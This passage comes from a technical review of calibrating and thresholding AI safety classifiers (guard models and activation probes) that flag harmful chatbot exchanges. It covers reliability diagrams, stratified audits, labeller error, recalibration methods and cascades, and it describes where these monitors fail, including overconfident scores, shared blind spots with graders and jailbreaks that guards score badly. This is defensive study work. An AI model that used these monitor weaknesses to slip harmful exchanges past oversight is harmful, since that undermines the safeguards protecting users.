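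This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, and the curve converges to the true one as the sample grows, provided the true rate never falls as the score rises. It still needs data at the ends of the curve. In the toy example, it puts the observed rate for scores of 0.7 and above at 100% based on only two labels.

Dimitriadis and colleagues add two kinds of band to their diagrams. A consistency band around the diagonal shows where the curve would usually fall if the classifier were calibrated. A confidence band around the measured curve shows where the true curve might be. Both assume that the cases are independent, but a user who tries the same jailbreak 50 times produces 50 closely related exchanges. A service that computes its bands by random resampling should therefore resample whole users rather than single exchanges.

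*Smooth ECE* (Blasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) uses no bins. The height of its curve at 0.7 is a weighted average over all the labelled exchanges, with the most weight on those that score near 0.7. Because the weights change gradually, a tiny change in the scores can't make the calibration error jump. This smoothing averages over exchanges with similar scores, which is different from averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens.

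### When harm is rare

None of these refinements solves the main problem for a safety classifier, which is that ECE weights each bin by its size. Suppose that the million exchanges in the running example fall into three score bands:

| Score | Exchanges | Mean score | Unsafe | Observed rate | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.58 | 80 | 8% | 0.0005 |
| 0.001–0.1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 1% | 0.00001 |
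| Below 0.001 | 998,000 | 0.00002 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |

The top scores are off by 50 percentage points, but the ECE is only about 0.0005. A second classifier with perfect top scores that gave 0.01 instead of 0.00002 to the exchanges in the bottom band would have an ECE nearly 20 times as high. That error would never affect a decision if the threshold were above 0.01.

Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving predictions below a cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001 out of the calculation. They proposed this for image classifiers with many categories, but it works here too. Including only the 2,000 exchanges that score above 0.001 raises the ECE from 0.0005 to 0.255.

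It is better still to report each of the top bins separately, with the number of exchanges, the mean score, and the observed rate with its interval, and to place a bin boundary at the service's threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) partly does this by reporting, alongside ECE, how often guard models are wrong with a confidence above 90%. But it divides these errors by the total number of test cases, which would make them look negligible again in real traffic. Dividing by the number of exchanges with high scores avoids that.

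The diagram needs different axes because, on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the lower two bands would be indistinguishable from the corner of the plot. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the score by ten, so bins for 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01 and so on have equal width. Distance from the diagonal then represents a ratio. The top band's scores are about seven times too high, and the other two bands' scores are two times too high. A logit scale also spreads out scores near 1, such as 0.99 and 0.999. A bin with no unsafe exchanges can't be plotted on either scale because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but its upper confidence limit can be plotted instead.

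Some classifiers produce almost no scores between 0 and 1, so their reliability diagrams have only two useful points, however many bins there are. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1.

### Auditing by stratified sampling

A random sample of 2,000 exchanges from the service would contain, on average, 0.2 harmful ones. A stratified sample gets around this by taking a larger share of the exchanges with high scores and then correcting for it. Each labelled exchange receives a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection, so an exchange with a 1 in 2 chance of selection stands for two. An audit of the three bands might look like this:

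| Score | Exchanges | Labelled | Unsafe found | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.001–0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Below 0.001 | 998,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 998 | 0 |

If every exchange in a bin is equally likely to be selected, the weights cancel and the observed rate is a simple fraction, such as 40/500. The weights matter when the service combines bins or when the chance of selection varies within a bin.

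Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. Leaving aside a factor for how many views an item gets, the chance of selection is proportional to:

score^γ + ε

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, because the weights can't correct for items that are never selected. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. In three policy areas, samples drawn with γ set to 1 contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

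Sampling can favour high scores too much. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. With γ at 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1 because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated every estimate. When the researchers made the scores much worse at separating violations from other content, the interval became 63% wider but the estimate stayed unbiased.

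The audit in the table works well for precision, which depends only on the exchanges that the service flags. The FNR is much harder to measure. If the threshold is 0.001, the service catches about 90 harmful exchanges a day and misses however many are in the bottom band. The audit found none there, but if a fraction q of that band is unsafe, the chance that 1,000 random labels include no unsafe exchange is:

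(1 − q)^1000

This probability is still 5% when q is 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the bottom band's 998,000 exchanges, or about 3,000, could be unsafe. The estimated FNR is 0% and the true FNR in this example is 10%, but the audit can't rule out an FNR as high as 97%.

If n labeled exchanges include no unsafe case, the upper limit on the unsafe rate is about 3/n. To rule out more than ten missed exchanges, the service would have to label about a quarter of the band (240,000 exchanges) and find no unsafe ones. A single unsafe exchange among the 1,000 sampled would carry a weight of 998 and raise the estimated number of harmful exchanges from 90 to 1,088.

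If the service has other evidence about the low-scoring exchanges, such as a second classifier or user reports, it can divide the band further and label more of the suspicious part. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every exchange has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The interval narrows only if the new evidence picks out harm that the first classifier missed, and the unsuspicious remainder will still be large. A service that labels only the exchanges it flags has no evidence about the FNR.

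### When the labels are wrong

So far, the labels have been perfect. Real annotators and language-model graders make mistakes, and when harm is rare, most of the damage comes from harmless exchanges that they label unsafe. Dobi and colleagues give the formula. If the true unsafe rate is q, and the labeller has a detection rate of r and an FPR of f, the measured rate is:

rq + f(1 − q)

For a labeller that catches 90% of unsafe exchanges and mislabels 0.1% of harmless ones, the results are:

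| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 81% |

These errors flatten the curve at both ends. A perfectly calibrated classifier would look overconfident, because its low scores would seem too low and its high scores too high. The distortion is much larger in relative terms at the bottom, where the measured rate is 100 times the true one.

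This labeller has the same error rates as the classifier in the running example, so if it labelled all the traffic, only 8% of its "unsafe" labels would be correct. In the stratified audit, it would produce on average one false "unsafe" label among the 1,000 exchanges from the bottom band. That label would have a weight of 998, so the mistake would raise the estimated FNR to about 92%.

If the labeller's error rates are known, Dobi and colleagues recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

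q = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

It is difficult to estimate f precisely enough. Suppose experts check the labeller on 10,000 harmless exchanges and find ten errors. The 95% interval for f runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and in the bottom band the difference between those two rates amounts to well over 1,000 mislabelled exchanges. The check also has to use the same kind of sample as the audit, because a labeller's error rate can differ between hard cases and ordinary traffic.

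It is often cheaper to have experts review every "unsafe" label from the bottom band. There will be few of them, and each has a large effect on the result. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimates suddenly move, it sends the most influential "violating" labels to experts before accepting the change as real. Expert review of these labels removes false alarms but doesn't find unsafe exchanges that the labeller called safe.

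Human labels include both false positives and missed violations. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers relabelled 500 comments that trained raters had already judged. They disagreed with at most 2% of the "violation" labels for any policy, but thought that 8% of the comments labelled as non-violations might break a rule. Some of those disagreements are probably the researchers' own errors, because they weren't trained raters and couldn't see the surrounding conversation. Even a small fraction of that 8% would matter in the bottom band, where wrongly labelling one exchange in a thousand as a non-violation would mean 998 missed cases.

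When Dobi and colleagues compared human reviewers at Pinterest with expert labels, the majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer. For exchanges that remain in dispute, a service can use the share of annotators who said "unsafe" as the label, so that three votes out of five count as 0.6. The diagram then shows whether the scores match the share of annotators who would call an exchange unsafe, not whether the exchange breaks the policy.

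Language-model graders make large audits affordable, but the choice of model affects the reliability curve. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, individual models' detection rates ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. The measured rate can't rise much above the grader's detection rate, so switching graders could move the top of the curve by about as much as their detection rates differ, even if the classifier stays the same.

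High agreement between graders is weaker evidence than it looks. Hu had two language models relabel 150 balanced items. Their agreement with the benchmark labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87. On balanced data, a kappa of 0.89 means agreeing on about 94% of items, which leaves far too much room for error when 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The two models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.92, which could mean that some labels were wrong or that the models made the same mistakes.

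The grader and the classifier are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they are similar models or learned from similar data. If both mistake the same harmless chemistry questions for dangerous ones, the grader will confirm the classifier's false alarms, and the classifier's high scores will look better calibrated than they are. If both miss the same disguised requests, the audit will also understate the FNR. Pinterest keeps its grader separate from the models that enforce its rules, and uses those models' scores only to decide what to sample.

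## How well calibrated guard models are, and what recalibration achieves

The first broad study of guard-model calibration, published by Liu and colleagues in October 2024, found large errors in all nine models it tested. Its figures therefore describe an older generation of guards. The study used twelve benchmarks and calculated ECE from the confidence in the predicted label, with 15 bins. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. Results on individual benchmarks varied far more. On prompts, the original Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set to 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help.

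Six of the nine guards, all except MD-Judge and the two versions of Nvidia's Aegis guard, were overconfident. In the examples that Liu and colleagues plot for these six, most labels had a confidence above 90%.

The researchers also tested the guards on jailbreaks, where the average ECE was 54.0% when the guards judged the prompts and 20.3% when they judged the responses. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a warning that accurate guards can still be unreliable. If both figures describe the same predictions, WildGuard's main problem on these prompts was low scores for jailbreaks that it did catch. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong labels. The rest of the ECE, more than 21 of the 34.9 points, would then come from labels that were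 right more often than their confidence implied.

WildGuard's calibration, like Llama Guard's, varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Its ECE was 9.2% on jailbroken responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. Some of this variation is noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses. With 50 responses spread evenly over five bins and 85% of the labels right, a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE of about 9% by chance. Every guard had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4. The attacks had failed, and the refusals were easy to label.

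### What the benchmark averages hide

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and HarmBench (239 prompts), contain only unsafe prompts, according to the dataset statistics in the paper's appendix. They therefore can't be used to measure false alarms. Higher unsafe scores also improve ECE on these sets, so a program that labels everything unsafe with 100% confidence has an ECE of zero.

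Leaving out these two benchmarks changes which guard looks best. WildGuard's average rises from 14.4% to 18.1%, while the average for the permissive version of Aegis falls from 22.0% to 15.5%, the lowest of the six guards that classify prompts.

Hu calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that Hu used as a moderator, had an ECE of 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it flagged 85% of the harmless items.

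Benchmarks with both kinds of item are also a poor guide to production. The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones. About 44% of that set is unsafe. If the same error rates held in the running example, where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, its labels would be right this often:

| Label | Correct on WildGuardMix | Correct in the service |
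|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 93% | 0.2% |
| "Safe" | 67% | 99.99% |
| Both | 72% | 97.6% |

The guard's "safe" labels are less reliable than its "unsafe" labels on the benchmark, but the reverse is true in the service. As in the earlier example, an ECE based on confidence in the label would hide this. If the guard were 100% confident in every label, its ECE would be 28% on the benchmark and 2.4% in the service.

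None of the mixed prompt benchmarks comes close to production conditions. Even ToxicChat, which has the smallest share of unsafe prompts, has 13%, over 1,000 times the base rate in the running example. An ECE measured on these sets shows that a guard's scores need checking, but it can't be used to predict the size or even the direction of the error in a particular service.

### Scores that respond to the wrong evidence

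Liu and colleagues ran two tests to find out where the errors come from. In the first, they gave each guard a single space as a prompt, and then the word "unsafe", neither of which is a harmful request. Llama Guard's probability of "safe" was 75.5% for the space and 18.2% for the word.

On the logit scale, the word moved WildGuard slightly more than Llama Guard. It multiplied WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by about 17, compared with about 14 for Llama Guard. WildGuard looks much steadier because its probability of "safe" only fell from 99.5% to 92.0%. Its label didn't change because it started much further from 50%.

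The second test checked whether guard models classify a response based on its prompt. The researchers took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a space. An empty response can't be harmful, so the probability of "safe" should have been high in both groups. For Llama Guard, it averaged 62.1% after safe prompts and 29.0% after unsafe ones. Llama Guard 3, a later version, had a wider gap, with averages of 62.9% and 16.4%.

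*Safety Reconstructed* found the same problem with real responses instead of blank ones. It paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

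When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the guard model has to score a safe response to an unsafe prompt. If it gives the refusal the same score as a harmful answer, recalibration can't separate the two.

### How the repairs work

The usual repairs leave the guard itself alone and transform its scores. In terms of the logit z for "unsafe", they are:

| Method | New score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
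| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | Labelled examples |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Labelled examples |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of z | More labelled examples |
| Contextual calibration | σ(z + c), with c from a blank input | One blank input |
| Batch calibration | σ(z + c), with c from the average prediction | Unlabelled examples |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. To find T, an engineer takes a labelled sample and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss:

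log loss = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the new score, and y is 1 for an unsafe exchange and 0 for a safe one. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An unsafe exchange that scores 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one that scores 0.5.

Temperature scaling doesn't change a score of 0.5, so the labels stay the same if the threshold is 0.5. Any other threshold has to be rescaled with the scores to preserve the labels.

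Platt scaling fits two numbers in the same way. The slope a multiplies each logit, as 1/T does, and the constant b shifts every logit up or down, so Platt scaling can correct scores that are too high overall as well as scores that are too extreme.

Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues used to draw reliability curves, can also recalibrate scores. The engineer fits the curve to a labelled sample, then replaces each score with the curve's height at that score.

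The 1,000 reported exchanges from the earlier reliability diagram show how the three methods differ. Treating every exchange as if it had its bin's mean score, the best temperature is about 1.17, and the best Platt values are about 0.68 for a and −1.0 for b:

| Original score | Observed rate | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
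| 0.30 | 20% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 50% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 92% | 73% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.081 before recalibration. Platt scaling cuts it to about 0.015, but temperature scaling raises it to about 0.096. Exchanges that scored 0.5 were unsafe only 30% of the time, and temperature scaling cannot change a score of 0.5. It still improves the log loss, which the fitting procedure minimises.

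Isotonic regression has an ECE of zero here because it copies the observed rates, including their random variation. A fair test needs a second labelled sample. The method also gives the same new score to every exchange on a flat stretch of the curve, so no threshold can separate those exchanges afterwards. The flat stretches can be long when there are few unsafe examples.

Contextual calibration and batch calibration need no labels. Their inventors designed them to remove a language model's bias towards particular answers, and Liu and colleagues tried them on guards. For contextual calibration, an engineer gives the guard a blank input and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". For each real input, the engineer divides the guard's two probabilities by the blank input's and rescales the results to add up to 1. This adds a constant to the logit:

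c = log[P(safe | blank) / P(unsafe | blank)]

Contextual calibration is based on the assumption that an unbiased model should give each answer 50% on a blank input, because the input contains no evidence. That makes sense for a quiz whose answers are equally common, but not for a safety classifier. A blank prompt is harmless, so WildGuard's 99.5% for "safe" was a good answer. Contextual calibration treats it as a bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a prompt's "unsafe" score from 1% to 67%.

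Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. Any input with the average score then gets 0.5. If the service in the running example had perfectly calibrated scores, their average would be 0.0001. Batch calibration would raise every score of 0.0001 to 0.5, which exactly reverses the correction for the base rate.

### What the repairs achieved

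Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words, and applied it to all the other benchmarks. On responses, this lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine guards, mostly by less than 3 points. The ECE of the HarmBench project's Mistral-based classifier fell from 17.8% to 14.6%. MD-Judge had been the best-calibrated guard, but its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Since MD-Judge wasn't overconfident, softening its scores probably made it underconfident.

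The choice of fitting data made a large difference. When the researchers fitted the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data, the ECE on its test set fell much further:

| Guard | Original | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
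| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Hu got stronger results with six general-purpose models acting as moderators. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, for example from 16.9% to 3.7% for Gemma-2-9B. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, with the same mix of topics and the same balance of harmful and harmless cases in both. The models were also extremely overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, so there was more to correct. Hu didn't apply the method to dedicated guards.

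A temperature that works on balanced data can make scores less accurate where harm is rare. Gemma's best temperature was 6.2, which would raise a score of 0.0001 to 0.18. If 0.0001 had been the right score for a typical exchange in the running example, the new scores would imply about 185,000 harmful exchanges a day. A service should therefore fit its correction on a sample of its own traffic. If it uses a stratified sample to find enough harmful cases, it should weight the log loss the same way as in the earlier audit.

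Contextual calibration appeared to be the best method for prompts mostly because of the two benchmarks with no safe items. It lowers the average ECE for five of the six guards, but for only two when those benchmarks are excluded. Llama Guard 3's reported average falls from 16.1% to 15.4%, but without the two benchmarks it rises from 19.2% to 19.9%.

WildGuard's results show the reason most clearly:

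| Benchmark | Share unsafe | ECE before | ECE after contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 100% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 31% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8% | 39.0% |

The near-perfect results at the top come from shifting the scores of almost every prompt towards "unsafe". In production, where almost all prompts are safe, the same shift would make the scores far too high to read as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag many safe prompts.

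Contextual calibration raised Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%. The guard gave a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe and a blank exchange 98.8%, so the method multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 10 for prompts and about 82 for responses. This helped on BeaverTails, where more than half of the responses are unsafe and Llama Guard 3 had missed 46% of those, but hurt on WildGuardMix, where five responses in six are safe.

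Batch calibration has the opposite problem on benchmarks that contain only unsafe items. It treats a high average score as bias and lowers the scores, which raised WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench prompts from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect the same cause, a mismatch between the method's assumptions and the proportions of safe and unsafe items. They conclude that no single method solves the problem.

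### Newer guard models

Liu and colleagues urged developers to publish calibration results with each new guard. Two of the newer sets of measurements come from outside the companies that built the guards. *Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, compares twelve existing guards with the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, on seven benchmarks that its authors kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training. It also uses the confidence in the predicted label. These are some of the results:

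| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Granite Guardian (2 billion parameters) | 25.8% | 65.4% |

Newer guards are not consistently better. Llama Guard 4 did worse on average than Llama Guard 3, and its log loss was 1.69 compared with 0.47, which suggests it made more mistakes with extreme confidence.

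For the second column, the researchers kept only the harmless prompts from the PHTest benchmark. This column has the opposite bias to SimpleSafetyTests, because a guard that calls everything safe would get a perfect result. Leaving the column out lowers WildGuard's average to 8.8% and raises Llama Guard 3's to 9.8%, which reverses their order. LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average, at 7.7%.

LLaDA-Guard calculates the log probability of the text given an unsafe label and given a safe label, and uses the difference as its logit. The researchers argue that this makes its scores more reliable than those of guards that only predict a label. To test this, they made the same model predict the label directly, and it got worse at detecting unsafe content. That test didn't measure calibration, so the better calibration could have another cause, such as the training data. The researchers also have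 an interest in their own guard doing well.

The same guard's results on the same benchmark can vary widely between studies. Llama Guard 3's ECE on XSTest prompts was 13.9% in Liu and colleagues' study and 7.7% in *Safety Reconstructed*. Differences in the instructions or the binning might explain this. It is therefore safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

Hu's balanced test adds four guards, with an ECE of 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma. The general-purpose models averaged 20.5%. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. Excluding guard-benchmark pairs with a known overlap, the guards averaged 13%.

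Like the 2024 study, the newer measurements therefore show that guards' scores are often wrong by around 10 percentage points or more on test data. They do not cover production traffic.

### Predicting harm early, and activation probes

A guard that scores a response while the chatbot is still writing is harder to calibrate, because the same opening words can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict the chance that a response will turn out unsafe from its first few tokens. For each opening, they had the chatbot write 16 continuations, and a judge model checked each resulting response. If the judge called 4 of the 16 unsafe, they trained the guard to predict 0.25 instead of a label of 0 or 1.

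With Qwen3-8B as the chatbot and prompts from the PKU dataset, ProbGuard had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best competing system, the version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because the researchers trained it for this task, while Qwen3Guard's developers trained theirs to judge the text so far. The observed rates also come from the researchers' own judge model, so any systematic mistakes by the judge would appear in both the training targets and the test. The result still shows that training on estimated probabilities can produce much better calibrated scores than training on labels, at least when the test cases resemble the training data.

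There is less evidence on activation probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. This category is broader than harmful exchanges. They used synthetic conversations for training and plotted reliability diagrams for their three best designs on six other datasets.

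Most points lay above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated how often a conversation was high-stakes. The error varied by dataset and was especially large for mental health conversations. Most of the language models tested for comparison were also poorly calibrated. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers removed the cases it marked as ambiguous, so real traffic would probably include harder cases.

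Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, and whether the probe overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on that proportion. Suppose that conversations with a probe score of 0.5 are high-stakes 70% of the time on balanced data. If only 1 in 10,000 of all conversations were high-stakes, the rate at that score would be about 0.02%, and the probe would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

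Because the scores were poorly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues treated the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty. They sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to a larger model for a second opinion. On balanced data, the median is a reasonable guess at the boundary between the two classes. But in a service where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is almost certainly harmless, and second opinions on exchanges that score near it would find almost no harmful ones. The researchers advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

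## How thresholds are set and whether they hold in use

Operators can set a classifier's threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is, capping the rate of false alarms on harmless data, minimising a weighted average of error rates, or using a statistical method that guarantees a maximum error rate. All four methods depend on data or assumptions that may not match the traffic the classifier later receives.

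### Setting a threshold by cost

Suppose that a false alarm costs c_FP, a miss costs c_FN, and an exchange has a probability p of being unsafe. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the exchange is safe. Letting it through costs p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

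If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The service should then flag exchanges above that threshold even when they are very probably harmless.

This rule requires calibrated probabilities. In the bell-curve illustration from the first section, the raw scores are far too high. An exchange with a raw score of 0.43 has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the right threshold on the raw scale is 0.43. That threshold produces about 3,340 false alarms and five misses a day, which together are as bad as 8,200 false alarms. The errors at the threshold of 0.52 are as bad as 11,000 false alarms. An engineer who applied the 0.1% threshold directly to the raw scores would flag almost every exchange.

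Estimating how much each error matters is harder than finding the formula. A false alarm might deny a student an answer, take ten minutes of a reviewer's time, or add a fraction of a cent to the service's computing costs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar objective that also subtracts a penalty for running the monitor. Gao measured the time and memory needed to read the activations, but not the burden of reviewing or blocking harmless cases, and used a false-alarm budget instead.

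### Setting a threshold by false-alarm budget

A service can set its threshold using a false-alarm budget, which is the share of harmless exchanges it is willing to flag. It scores a large set of harmless exchanges and puts the threshold where only that share scores above it. For a budget of 0.1% and 100,000 exchanges, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest scores. This method doesn't require calibrated scores or examples of harm.

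Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Some of those conversations may be harmful, so strictly speaking this caps the flag rate rather than the false positive rate.

Giving every classifier the same budget also makes their miss rates comparable. On about 7,000 exchanges from professional attempts to extract weapons information, the probe did almost as well as a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller guard model. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than either guard model did. Classifiers with the same overall budget can therefore flag chemists' harmless requests at very different rates.

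A false-alarm budget puts no limit on misses. If a classifier ranks exchanges badly, a 0.1% budget may catch almost nothing.

### Setting a threshold by weighted error

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a validation set:

weighted error = (50 × FPR + 5 × FNR) / 55

The false positive rate (FPR) here is measured on ordinary prompts. The full formula also gives a weight of 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, and the researchers were more willing to accept these errors. Their validation set contained no such questions, so that weight affected the probes' test scores but not their thresholds.

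In the running example, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the FPR has ten times the weight of the FNR. This is because the two rates have different denominators. One extra false alarm raises the FPR by 1/999,900, which adds 0.00005 to the top of the fraction, while one extra miss raises the FNR by 1/100, which adds 0.05.

In general, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss is:

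(weight on FNR / weight on FPR) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

With the same 50-to-5 weighting, one miss counts as much as about 10 false alarms if 1 exchange in 100 is harmful, and about 100,000 if 1 in a million is. So if a service copies another service's weights but has a different base rate, a miss will count as much as a different number of false alarms. It is safer to decide that number first and then use the base rate to work out the weights. For example, if a miss should count as much as 100 false alarms and 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the weight on the FPR should be 100 times the weight on the FNR.

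### Cascades and their thresholds

A cascade handles easy cases with a low-compute classifier and the rest with one that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues tested a version that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The prompt passes if the score is at or below the lower threshold, and the system flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

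The cost rule determines where the two thresholds should go. Suppose a false alarm has a cost of 1, a miss has a cost of 1,000, and a second check has a cost of 0.01 and is always right. If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, the average cost is 1,000p for letting it through and 1 − p for flagging it. The service should use the second check when both of these exceed 0.01, which means whenever p is between 0.001% and 99%. The lower threshold is so low because a miss has 100,000 times the cost of a check. In practice the second classifier also makes mistakes, which narrows the range.

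Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. The evidence for these gains is limited because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also used the test data to find the best operating points, which they considered acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

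Cunningham and colleagues' production cascade has no upper threshold for the probe, so the probe can't refuse anything alone. When its score passes the threshold, a guard model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the guard model gives −4, the guard model's logit outweighs the probe's, and the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a score of about 0.33.

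The probe escalated 5.5% of production traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Refusing 5.5% of traffic would be intolerable, but the probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

The first classifier's threshold also needs to be low, because harmful exchanges it misses never reach the second classifier. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 88%. In an earlier cascade with a small guard model as the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The small model cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, but it accounted for 77% of the total cost because it checked every exchange.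 Using a probe as the first stage instead removes most of that cost.

The base rate of harmful exchanges also differs between the two classifiers. Suppose the probe in the running example escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones. About 1 in 560 of the exchanges that reach the second classifier is then harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 in all traffic. The service should therefore check the second classifier's calibration on escalated exchanges rather than on a sample of all traffic.

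### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that meets its budget on one sample of harmless exchanges may exceed it on the next by chance. A service can limit the probability of this by using a large enough sample.

Suppose that the service takes m harmless exchanges at random from its traffic and uses their highest score as the threshold. The threshold flags none of the sample, but its true FPR is above zero. For the true FPR to exceed some limit α, all m exchanges must have come from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of harmless traffic. The probability of that is:

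P(true FPR > α) = (1 − α)^m

The service wants this probability to be at most δ. Taking logarithms of (1 − α)^m ≤ δ and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

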